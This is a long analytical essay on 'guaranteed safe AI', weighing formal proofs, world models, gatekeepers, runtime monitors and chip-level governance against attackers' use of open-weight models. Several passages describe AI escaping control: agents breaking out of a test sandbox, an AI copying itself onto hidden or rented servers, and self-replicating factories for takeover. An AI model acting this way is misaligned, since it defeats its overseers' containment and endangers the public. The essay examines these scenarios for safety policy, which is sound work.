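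In a comment on the essay, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea that "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is a fair complaint about the word "guarantee", which can sound unconditional. But the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and a monitor checks part of that condition while the system runs. Ammann describes monitoring as defence in depth.

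Designers can also limit how long each proof has to hold. An AI might run the tank for an hour and continue only if the verifier approves its plan for the next hour; otherwise, the heater switches off. A shorter period has fewer steps at which the model can be wrong, so the lower bound (1 − ε)ⁿ stays higher. It also gives uncertainty less time to grow. If the tank warms by between 1.2 and 1.8°C a second, the range of predicted temperatures is 0.6°C wide after one second of heating and 36°C wide after a minute. But a shorter period also gives the verifier less time to check each new plan.

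Proving that a system is safe for a short period isn't enough if the system could end that period unable to avoid harm. For example, a car may be safe for the next second but already be going too fast to avoid the wall ahead.

The simplex architecture addresses this problem. An unverified advanced controller normally runs the system. A decision module monitors it and hands control to a simpler baseline controller before it is too late for that controller to keep the system safe. In the original design, engineers have to verify both the decision module and the baseline controller. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) adapted the architecture, then about 20 years old, to systems with many components.

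Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need to verify the baseline controller. Their decision module always keeps a stored plan that it has already checked, and it works as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes the next command.
2. The baseline controller adds a sequence of commands meant to keep the system safe afterwards.
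3. The module checks whether the combined plan is "permanently safe". The system must stay within its limits while it carries out the plan, and forever after if it keeps repeating the last command, under every disturbance that the model allows.
4. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored one. If it fails, or if checking it takes too long, the module keeps the old plan.
5. The module carries out the first command of the stored plan and keeps the rest for the next step.

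For the tank, "heater off forever" is a permanently safe plan. "Heater on for one second, then off forever" is also permanently safe whenever the sensor reads below 77°C, because the true temperature is then below 78°C and can rise by at most 2°C.

The safety proof is short. The system starts with a permanently safe plan. After each command, the rest of the plan is still permanently safe, and the module replaces it only with another permanently safe plan. The system therefore stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, provided the module is correct and its model is accurate.

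A module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but it would be useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove that the advanced controller stays in control throughout if three conditions hold. First, each of its commands must be recoverable, meaning that a permanently safe plan still exists afterwards. Second, the baseline controller must find a safe plan beginning with the proposed command whenever one exists. Third, the module must accept every safe plan.

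Ammann cites this design to show that proofs about the advanced controller need to cover only the next few steps. That is true, but the module still has to verify that the backup plan is safe indefinitely. This is easy for a tank that can be switched off and harder for an aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s that flew towards each other across a circle. The baseline controller used neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two aircraft come within 175 feet of each other, inside the 500-foot limit that defines a near mid-air collision. When the decision module enforced a separation of 1,500 feet, the aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet.

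A margin of half a foot is enough when the module predicts the aircraft's paths with the same flight model that the simulation uses. In real flight, even a small modelling error could make the aircraft break the 1,500-foot rule, although it would still be far outside the 500-foot limit. Accounting for uncertainty need not be slow. In a separate robot simulation, the researchers allowed for bounded sensor errors by computing every position the robots might reach, which took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop.

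More seriously, the backup may depend on the same mistaken model as the main controller. If an unexpected chemical reaction starts at 70°C, "heater off forever" may not be safe. A monitor would detect the tank warming with its heater off, but the backup would have no way to stop it. The tank would need an emergency drain or a cooling system, and its designers would have had to install one without knowing about the reaction.

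### Writing the assumptions down

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to doubts about world models by pointing out that any safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. Suppose an autonomous car drives a million miles without its test driver intervening. Its maker might infer that it will fail less than once per million miles on similar roads. That inference assumes other drivers will keep behaving as they did during the test, but they may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them. A test report can leave this assumption unstated. To build a world model, somebody has to write down what other drivers might do, and a regulator can then challenge that assumption.

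This is a good argument for making safety claims open to inspection. It is less convincing as evidence that the claims are true, because a written assumption can still be false and the list includes only what the people who wrote it thought of. The tank's model doesn't mention a reaction at 70°C, so an auditor would have to notice the omission. Ammann expects this kind of auditing to become more important as AI takes over the search for proofs, because trust will then depend more on the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore wants tools that help people find edge cases and hidden assumptions.

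Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach modestly, arguing only that it isn't clear that it needs more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than other approaches do. Guaranteed safe AI doesn't promise "100% safety", and it doesn't align an AI's goals with human values or solve AI risk as a whole. Each application may be narrow, but Ammann hopes that AI-assisted modelling will make it practical to build many of them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect partial successes, including remote off switches and AI chips that work only in permitted places, to be useful even if the most ambitious plans fail.

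The approach offers no guarantee above the capability ceiling, so anyone who relies on it needs a separate way to judge whether a particular AI, including today's most capable, is still below that ceiling.

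## The case that proof leaves the main risks in place

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI limit their claims to AI below a capability ceiling. Sceptics reply that even below that ceiling, proofs would not cover the most serious dangers. Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay gives five reasons, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library that about a million developers use, added others in a talk that year. Both dispute what advocates of formal verification promise, but neither opposes the method itself. Dickson expects it to keep making drones and cars safer, and Hatfield-Dodds wants it to be one of several safety methods.

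### Proofs about symbols

Dickson's first point is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and symbols describe a physical machine only approximately. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to show that its landing software would not fail through its own bugs. The proof did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50 to about 40 per cent.

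Dickson adds that no engineered system in the physical world has a formal guarantee of good behavior. A commenter offered ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that researchers verified in 2015, as a counterexample. It supports both sides, because the researchers proved results about moving aircraft, but only for part of the problem. They also assumed that the aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical faults.

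Ammann's reply is that a cautious approximation can still support a true conclusion. That is correct, but someone has to know that the approximation is cautious enough. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, explain why no proof can settle this. They list four conditions for a proof to show that a deployed system is safe:

- The verifier accepts only valid proofs.
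- The underlying mathematical theory is consistent.
- The specification means what people intend.
- The model fits the deployed system.

Mathematicians rely on the first three as well. The fourth has no counterpart in pure mathematics, because a theorem about prime numbers doesn't have to fit a physical system. People can judge how well a model fits the actual system only by comparing the two, and adversaries will make the same comparison. Kang and Kim's example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment because one component could do more than its testers had assumed. This argument applies to every guarantee about the physical world, however narrow.

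Dickson also doubts that probabilities help. Ammann points out that a proved upper bound on a probability is stronger than an estimate, even if it falls short of certainty. Dickson replies that against an adversary, only a bound very close to zero is worth having. If each attempt to misuse a machine has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This argument is good where a single failure would be catastrophic, but weaker for a power grid, where a proof that the yearly risk of a blackout is below 1 per cent could be very useful.

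### Things that are hard to define or measure

Many of the threats that worry people most are too complex to model, according to Dickson. To prove that a chatbot's answer will never misinform anyone, a modeller would have to know who will read it and how they will interpret it. The user might put the answer in a political speech or email it to a stranger. Misinformation is also hard to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

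The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, similarly finds that formal verification scales poorly and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning. Proponents largely concede this, and Ammann excludes chatbots. The objection defeats a guarantee against "harm" in general, but not one about a temperature or voltage.

Dickson's third limitation is that predictions require data on initial conditions, which for threats to people could mean detailed data about bodies and brains. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

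Omohundro replied that simulating a system from its exact starting state is only one way to prove something about it. Suppose a weight of mass m hangs on a spring of stiffness k, with no friction. Its energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx², where x is its distance from the resting point and v is its speed. This energy never changes, so the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from that point. An engineer who knows only an upper limit on the starting energy can calculate a permanent limit on how far the weight will move, without measuring where it began.

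Another commenter thought it very unlikely that complex neural networks have such neat simplifications, which seems right. Missing data is a serious obstacle to guarantees that depend on predicting what someone will think, but it matters much less when a simple bound is enough.

Dickson's fourth limitation is that AI's help with building models would come too late. AI would help to find proofs, but Dickson expected no comparable help with models until AI was superintelligent. Experts had already spent millions of hours on these modelling problems, so AI at the level of a human expert might not add much.

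The prediction about proofs was right. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many with Lean code. It is harder to judge how much AI will help with modelling. Ammann's May 2026 thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme moves £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for modelling and proof, partly because AI had advanced faster than expected. Ammann hopes that AI assistants will draft models and find counterexamples while people audit the results. Even if that works, somebody will still have to check the drafts against the real world, and experiments can be slow.

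*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) raises a more mathematical objection, arguing that any sound verification system leaves some instances unprovable, however much computing power it has. The idea goes back to a related theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If a sound proof system whose rules fit in a short program could prove that some string has complexity above a billion, another short program could search through all possible proofs, find the first one of this kind and print its string. That would be a contradiction, because the string can only be printed by a program more than a billion bits long. So no such proof exists, although almost all very long strings are that complex.

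This rules out a verifier that approves everything safe, but not a gatekeeper that blocks whatever it can't verify.

### Matching the proof to the machine

Suppose a company sells a controller for the heated tank, together with a safety proof. The buyer can check the proof but can't easily tell whether it describes the controller they received. The circuit board might contain a manufacturing defect or a secret backdoor. A customer who uses an AI over the internet can't inspect anything. Dickson lists this problem as the fifth limitation and concludes that such proofs would need continuous physical inspections, with access to the hardware and source code. AI companies would probably refuse, and the inspectors' access would create new security risks.

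Ammann proposes combining proofs with cryptographic authentication, possibly using flexHEG, a proposed mechanism for building governance rules into hardware. For the tank, authentication could work as follows:

1. The company publishes a hash of the exact program it verified.
2. A security chip in the controller computes the hash of the program that the controller loads.
3. The chip signs the result with a key that never leaves it.
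4. The buyer checks the signature and compares the two hashes.

If they match and the chip reports accurately, the buyer knows which program is running. Ammann acknowledges that people also need to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware. A signature on a program cannot show whether the installer attached the temperature sensor to the tank or to the wall behind it.

In a 2026 thesis, Ammann treats the problem as open and names three fields to build on: supply-chain security, confidential computing (which isolates a computation inside protected hardware) and zero-knowledge proofs (which show that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it). Zero-knowledge proofs would help with Dickson's worry about access, because a company could prove facts about its code without publishing it, but they wouldn't reveal a badly placed sensor.

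A machine that matches its proof on delivery can also stop matching it later. Omohundro cited the container ship that lost power in 2024 and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, and asked what designs with guaranteed protection would be worth. A commenter replied that preventing such a crash takes more than good design. Managers must also approve the design without cutting safety features, the shipyard must build it as specified, the operator must follow the maintenance manual, and nothing too unusual can happen during the ship's life. The commenter doubted that the design had failed in Baltimore.

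Omohundro agreed about today's world, but expected robots to do much of the physical work in future, under provable rules covering everything from raw materials to maintenance. The same problem would then arise for the robots and their sensors, which would have to match their own proofs. Every guarantee about a physical machine has this problem. It should be manageable for a few control rooms that inspectors can visit, but much harder for an AI service that strangers reach over the internet.

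### Does a world model only move the problem?

Hatfield-Dodds first argues that AI models are too large for verification tools to handle usefully, since even a small one has a few billion parameters. Treating those parameters as exact real numbers doesn't help, because computers round. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 instead of 1. Ammann and Omohundro mostly agree, which is why they would put the proof at the gate. This objection applies only to proofs about a large network's own behavior.

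Hatfield-Dodds raises a broader objection to world models in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that they only move the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality and that the verification is sound. Researchers would do better to spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

Kang and Kim agree that a proof moves the risk, but they think this is worthwhile. Without a proof, people have to trust each new program on more inputs than anyone can test. With one, they rely partly on the consistency of a mathematical theory that experts have studied for a century, and partly on a shared proof checker such as Lean. Lean's developers fixed several soundness bugs in 2026, including some that AI helped find, and each fix benefits everyone who uses Lean.

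A proof still depends on how well its model fits reality, and threat modelling is a good way to examine that fit. An engineer might list an ice pack on the tank's sensor as a threat, add a second sensor, and then prove that the controller handles a low reading from either one. The two methods work well together, but a proof will not improve a poor list of threats, so Hatfield-Dodds is right about priorities when the list is poor.

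In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but about current or near-future AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. This is a strong argument against using a success in one domain to promise safety in another. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would count as closed and well understood, but nobody in the discussion gave an estimate.

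The same commenter dismisses the idea that over-approximations can be both sound and informative. Interval arithmetic, a simple way to bound the result of a calculation, shows why this is difficult. If x lies between 0 and 1, the method takes the worst case for each x separately and concludes that x − x lies between −1 and 1. That is true but useless, because the answer is always 0. In a large calculation, these overestimates can accumulate until the bound excludes nothing. Omohundro noted that better methods track which quantities are related, though doing this fully for a large network would take a huge amount of computation. Smaller systems with simple dynamics, like the tank, don't have this difficulty.

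Hatfield-Dodds called the whole approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. In 2024 Hatfield-Dodds had offered to bet that nobody would design a mechanical lock with a proof that it can't be picked, and make at least three working copies, by the end of 2026. Experts would then have until the end of 2027 to try to pick it. A lock is a good test because it is about as simple as a useful physical device can be. The Safeguarded AI programme is now funding eight projects in cybersecurity. They may show that proof can protect software on a large scale, but they will reveal less about locks, tanks and power stations.

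### Withstanding attacks and causing no harm

A commenter on Dickson's essay who strongly supports proof-carrying code pointed out that programmers can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, or that no input makes it write outside its own memory. Such a proof covers every possible input but needs only the program's code and a description of what the program should do.

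Proving that the program harms nothing else is very different. Suppose an old version of the MySQL database server has an unknown flaw, triggered by a certain series of ordinary queries that each look harmless. To prove that a program will never send that series, a verifier would need the code of the server and of every other system the program might reach. Programmers could forbid the program to affect anything, but then it would be useless. Harm to a human body would be even harder to rule out, because nobody can describe a body as completely as software, which can be known down to the last bit.

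The best reply is to prove the server safe instead. If its owner proves that no series of queries can corrupt the data, nothing has to be proved about the programs that send them. This also takes less work, since 1,000 programs and 1,000 servers would need only 1,000 proofs, one per server, rather than a million to check every pair. Omohundro's aim of building infrastructure that AI can't break into follows this approach. It protects only what people have rebuilt and verified, which can't include their own bodies. The asymmetry is therefore an objection to guarantees that an AI will do no harm, but not to guarantees that a particular server will withstand the AI.

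### Tools in a loop

Some advocates of proof want AI to write verified software that people would use instead of generally capable AI. Hatfield-Dodds likes verified software but expects machine learning to remain better at some tasks, so people who used it for those tasks would still face its risks. Tegmark wants AI to write both the code and its proof. He reports that AI is getting much better at an easier task, proving that code somebody else wrote meets its specification. That helps when somebody can say precisely what the code should do, but nobody has a precise specification for recognizing a tumour in a scan.

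Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a world with only tools would be unstable. Someone could ask a tool for the best action, written as commands for a robot. A few more lines of code could carry out the commands, send the results back to the tool and repeat the request, which would make the tool part of an agent.

A gatekeeper can still guarantee safety in a loop, because a proof that every step preserves safety covers any number of steps, as it did for the tank. *Containment Verification* (2026) applies a proof at this boundary to PocketFlow, a framework for building AI agents that allows four kinds of action. The guarantee doesn't depend on the AI's goals.

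The proof depends on every outside effect passing through the verified boundary. It leaves out timing, hardware behavior and side channels (unintended ways for information to leak), and it covers only requirements that someone can state in terms of the system's actions, events and internal state. Within those limits, it is a good answer to the argument about loops. But someone who connects a tool to their own robot can leave out the gate.

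## Whether guarantees on some systems protect against people who use others

Leaving out the gate is only one way to do harm with AI while other people's systems have safety proofs. How much those proofs protect everyone else depends largely on whether a dangerous person would give up when one system becomes safe or switch to another.

### Five unsafe actors

Suppose a company runs a powerful AI behind a gatekeeper. The AI can install software on a customer's computers only if a proof shows that the software won't delete or leak the customer's files.

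A customer could use this system for harm that the specification doesn't cover, for example by asking for a program that sends out thousands of fake invoices. The proof holds and the customer's files are safe, but the people who pay the invoices lose their money. To make the gatekeeper block fraud, somebody would have to define fraud formally.

The company itself could write a bad specification or turn the gatekeeper off. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a similar "bad principal problem" for alignment. The paper uses "alignment" to mean how far an AI acts as its developer intends, so if the developer wants to do harm, a better-aligned AI makes the harm easier. Gatekeepers have the same weakness because they enforce whatever specification their owners load. The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that somebody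 could write a specification that tells an AI to do as much harm as possible. The multiple signatures in Tegmark and Omohundro's design would stop one rogue engineer, but not a company whose managers all agree.

A thief could copy the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it does, and run them on another computer without the gatekeeper. Proofs can help prevent the theft, because verified server software gives an intruder fewer ways in, but an employee with legitimate access could still take the weights.

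Another developer might never adopt guarantees, and nothing the first company proves would apply to that developer's AI. If that developer publishes its AI's weights, the result is much like a theft of weights, except that anyone can legally get a copy.

Finally, an AI might run on hidden infrastructure, either because it copied itself there or because somebody built it in secret. A gatekeeper could have stopped the AI from copying itself out if every route out of the company's computers passed through the gatekeeper, but it has no effect on a copy that is already running elsewhere. There may also be no person behind that copy for the police to deter.

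### The arithmetic of partial coverage

Suppose twenty developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2 per cent. If eighteen of them adopt perfect guarantees, only two can still cause a catastrophe, and the risk falls to 1 − 0.99², or 2.0 per cent.

This calculation works for accidents because making one laboratory safer doesn't move its accidents to another. Each guarantee therefore reduces the total number of accidents, whatever other developers do.

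Attackers can switch to systems without guarantees. Suppose the whole 18.2 per cent risk comes from people who want to cause a catastrophe and will use any capable AI they can get. If eighteen of the twenty systems have guarantees, these people can use either of the other two, and the risk is still 18.2 per cent. It stays there when the nineteenth developer adds a guarantee and drops to zero only when the twentieth does.

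The truth probably lies between these extremes. Let k be the number of developers without guarantees, and let d be the share of the danger at the other 20 − k developers that moves to one of those k. If k is at least 1, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.99^(k + d(20 − k)).

| Developers with guarantees | No danger moves (d = 0) | Half moves (d = 0.5) | All moves (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
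| 10 | 9.6% | 14.0% | 18.2% |
| 18 | 2.0% | 10.5% | 18.2% |
| 19 | 1.0% | 10.0% | 18.2% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If half the danger moves from developers with guarantees to those without, extending guarantees from eighteen developers to nineteen reduces the risk by only half a percentage point, while covering the last developer reduces it by ten points.

Even for accidents, 2.0 per cent may be too optimistic, because careful developers are likely to adopt guarantees first. If the two developers that refuse them each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the remaining risk is almost 10 per cent.

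Guest and colleagues warn that safety work can create a false sense of security, leading people to skip precautions they would otherwise take. If 90 per cent of developers had guarantees, the danger from accidents would fall by roughly 90 per cent, but the danger from attacks might not fall at all. A regulator who heard the 90 per cent figure might well assume that both had fallen by that much.

### Restricting every source

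If attackers can easily switch systems, guarantees have to cover every system worth switching to. Guest and colleagues recommend that governments block malicious actors from the large computing clusters they would need to develop very capable AI, and consider limits on the open release of the most powerful models.

Near-universal adoption is hard to get. If each of twenty developers has an independent 95 per cent chance of accepting the rules, the chance that all twenty accept is 36 per cent. Going first is also unattractive, because a developer pays for its own proofs and is still exposed to whatever the others release. A government can force holdouts to comply if they are within its borders or depend on its exports, but it may be unable to compel the rest.

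Omohundro described the end point of this strategy in 2024, when he wrote of designs that would guarantee peace and abundance, but only if all AIs operated under a single proven infrastructure. Attackers would then have no unguarded system to switch to, so the value of d would no longer matter.

Omohundro was replying to a commenter who had pointed out that an AI could act outside human infrastructure. It might build its own in a hidden place, underground or off the planet, and use self-replicating factories to make whatever it needed to take over. Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem and expected the risk to be greatest before the single infrastructure was in place. He suggested networks of sensors on provable hardware. Countries might allow these sensors on their territory if a proof showed that the sensors would transmit nothing except reports of one specified thing,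 such as an undeclared data centre. He added that he didn't yet understand the dynamics very well.

The hidden factory would need capable robots, and somebody might notice the digging. An AI could also hide on servers rented under a false name, where sensors that look for secret data centres wouldn't find it. Those servers would need built-in safeguards to block it from running. Omohundro's design therefore works only if, before a dangerous AI gets loose, the proven infrastructure includes every computer that could run one. Nobody in the exchange explained how to do this in time.

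### Hardening the targets

People can also protect the things that attackers want to damage. Suppose the owner of a power grid proves that no message from the internet can alter the grid's control software. As with a verified database server, the proof holds no matter who sends the messages. Its adversary class therefore effectively includes outside actors, such as a stolen copy of an AI or an AI that nobody knows about.

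The incentives are also better, because a grid operator that pays for such a proof gets most of the benefit even if no other operator does the same.

Attackers can switch targets as well as tools. If sixty of a country's hundred power stations are secure, attackers may turn to the other forty, and the number of successful attacks may hardly fall. But they can then shut down at most forty stations at once, instead of a hundred. Guarantees on the systems of eighteen out of twenty AI developers set no such limit, because one AI without a guarantee can attack all hundred stations.

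Barak argues more broadly that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. With its estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, North Korea might have ruled much of the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Barak argues that people could likewise survive a hostile superintelligence if defenders had enough superintelligent AI of their own. Very large attacks may also be disproportionately difficult, since killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing the same number in many smaller ones.

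Barak acknowledges that how large an advantage defenders need will vary with the kind of attack. A hundredfold advantage in resources is more than enough if defenders need ten times the attackers' resources to keep a bank's software secure, but too little if they need a thousand times as much to protect a population from an engineered virus. Proofs can reduce the resources needed to defend software, but not those needed to protect human bodies.

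Speed matters as well as resources. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied the period after Firefox's developers publish a security fix, which reveals where the flaw is, but before users receive it. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who rely on patching can therefore help attackers every time they publish a fix. A proof that rules out a class of flaws avoids this problem for that class, because there is nothing to fix. But somebody has to finish the verified software and get people to install it, and old versions can stay in use for years.

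### ARIA's change of plan

The leaders of the Safeguarded AI programme started with the first of the two strategies and moved towards the second, so the programme's history is useful evidence about both. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

The first change came in November 2025. ARIA had been about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple told ARIA that he would probably have rejected every applicant, because he now expected ordinary AI development to supply most of the abilities the programme needed. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He proposed a formally verified firewall as an early demonstration. It would secure connections in power grids, water systems and air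 traffic control that once ran over dedicated wires but increasingly run over the internet.

ARIA then dropped a planned round of funding for AI that controls physical systems and moved its applied work towards cybersecurity. It had wanted to show companies a much safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to ARIA's programme page, progress in AI had since disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A safer way to offer AI does little to protect against people who can download a dangerous model and run it themselves.

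In the May 2026 thesis for the programme, Ammann adds a political reason, which is that timely international consensus on gatekeepers "has become less likely". The programme now concentrates instead on societal resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and failures. It starts with cybersecurity, where an earlier American programme, HACMS, had shown that verified components could resist attack. ARIA is spending £22 million on the eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

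This is a small group's forecast about politics, and it could be wrong. But it deserves some weight because the group designed the original plan around gatekeepers and had good reason to want it to succeed. They haven't concluded that gatekeepers don't work. Companies may still use them to prevent accidents and control their own AI, and the new thesis includes plans for verified controllers in energy and transport.

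### How far behind open-weight models are

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The closer such models are to the best closed ones, the easier it is for an attacker to switch and the higher d is likely to be.

By one general measure, the best open-weight model is about three months behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took each leading open-weight model's score and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

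The gap is wider for hacking, which matters more here. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks on company networks, one of which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that the models trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a different index and puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

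In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held while open-weight models had become more capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June on three new simulated networks. Neither completed the hardest network. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) explains that Anthropic restricts access to Mythos so that it can block dangerous requests, but Moonshot can't control how people use Kimi once they have downloaded it. Each successful attack by Kimi in the tests cost about $42.

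These results may overstate the danger to well-defended organisations. The networks in AISI's July tests had no active defenders, and the tests did not penalise models for setting off alarms. The comparisons also use models available to the public or selected customers, so open-weight models may be further behind the leading companies' private models.

If every closed developer adopted perfect guarantees tomorrow and the open-weight developers did not, an attacker who wanted today's best hacking abilities without a developer restricting their use would have to wait roughly four to seven months, assuming the gap between open and closed models stays the same. The delay helps if defenders use it to secure their systems, and AISI describes the gap as a period for preparation. It is too short to rebuild much of a country's software, though AI is making verification faster.

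### How widely people use them

Open-weight models are now ordinary commercial tools. In a survey of software developers for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79 per cent used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones, with half using both. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of all AI users, but open models are heavily used elsewhere too. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. That was twice what OpenAI had been processing for outside developers in late March.

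The users include well-known American companies. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which used Chinese models for jobs such as customer assistance and programming. Nobody has a full list, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found much of this use hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without saying where it came from. That would make it hard for any government to require a guarantee on every copy.

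Most of these users are harmless, but the committees also describe a case that fits the worry about outside actors. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the committees cite, the attacker used a freely available Chinese hacking tool powered by a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open-weight AI. A gatekeeper on an American company's AI would have made no difference to that attack, though better security at the banks might have helped.

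### What hardware can enforce

Tegmark and Omohundro answer that a downloaded model still needs a chip, and the chip could be designed not to run it. The most developed proposal for such chips is flexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantees"). Ammann and Dalrymple are among its authors, and ARIA commissioned the report that sets it out, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues' *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). As *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains, each AI chip would get a second processor that checks how people use the chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Either the chip's owner or a group of countries acting by agreement could change the rules over time.

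The full mechanism would mainly go into new chips, and older ones would keep running for years with few or no guarantees. If the world's total AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the mechanism, older chips would provide half of that power after one year and an eighth after three. But there would be almost as many of them as before, and attackers don't need most of the world's chips. Mozilla found that the best model able to run on a single server scored only ten points below the overall leader on a general index, and the best model able to run on a single chip scored 23 points below. Controls on large clusters can limit who trains a frontier model, but they do much less to limit who runs a published one.

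Hardware that enforces rules is also less developed than hardware that monitors compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by how soon they could work. Most of the feasible ones monitor chips or help officials administer rules. On-chip computation meters and off switches are still in research and development. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes enforcement mechanisms as mostly policy proposals that engineers couldn't yet build. It adds that these proposals tend to assume the threat is a person who shouldn't have the chip, when the threat might be the AI running on the chip.

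Location checks are closer to practical use. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. This limit holds if the reply comes from the chip itself and nobody has extracted its secret key. The check shows roughly where the chip is, but not what it is running.

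### Whom the rules would bind

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would put such checks into law. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (November 2026) relayed an interview with Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill. Foster said that representatives of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had told him privately that they could implement the bill's tracking measures. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called the measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

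*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. Within a year of becoming law, the bill would require a security mechanism on advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so that officials can tell whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, and periodic inspections could be enough. Rehman, who has no legal training, seems right to object that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise a smuggler can move the evidence before the inspectors arrive.

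On 8 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the House had added the bill to its annual defence bill and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. Even if passed, the bill would bind companies that export chips and the foreign customers who receive them. It deals with smuggling, so it would not require a safety proof for anything run on the chips. It would not cover an attacker who rents American servers to run a downloaded model.

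The US government has been more inclined to promote open models than restrict them. The Mozilla report notes that it debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. In September, Congress advanced a bill to encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House committees' recommendations also begin with building an American alternative. If that succeeds, American companies may depend less on China, but attackers will have more unguarded models to use.

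A ban on future releases would leave existing models in circulation. AISI points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to withdraw the model or monitor its users, and that users can remove its safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro will therefore remain available to attackers whatever Congress decides.

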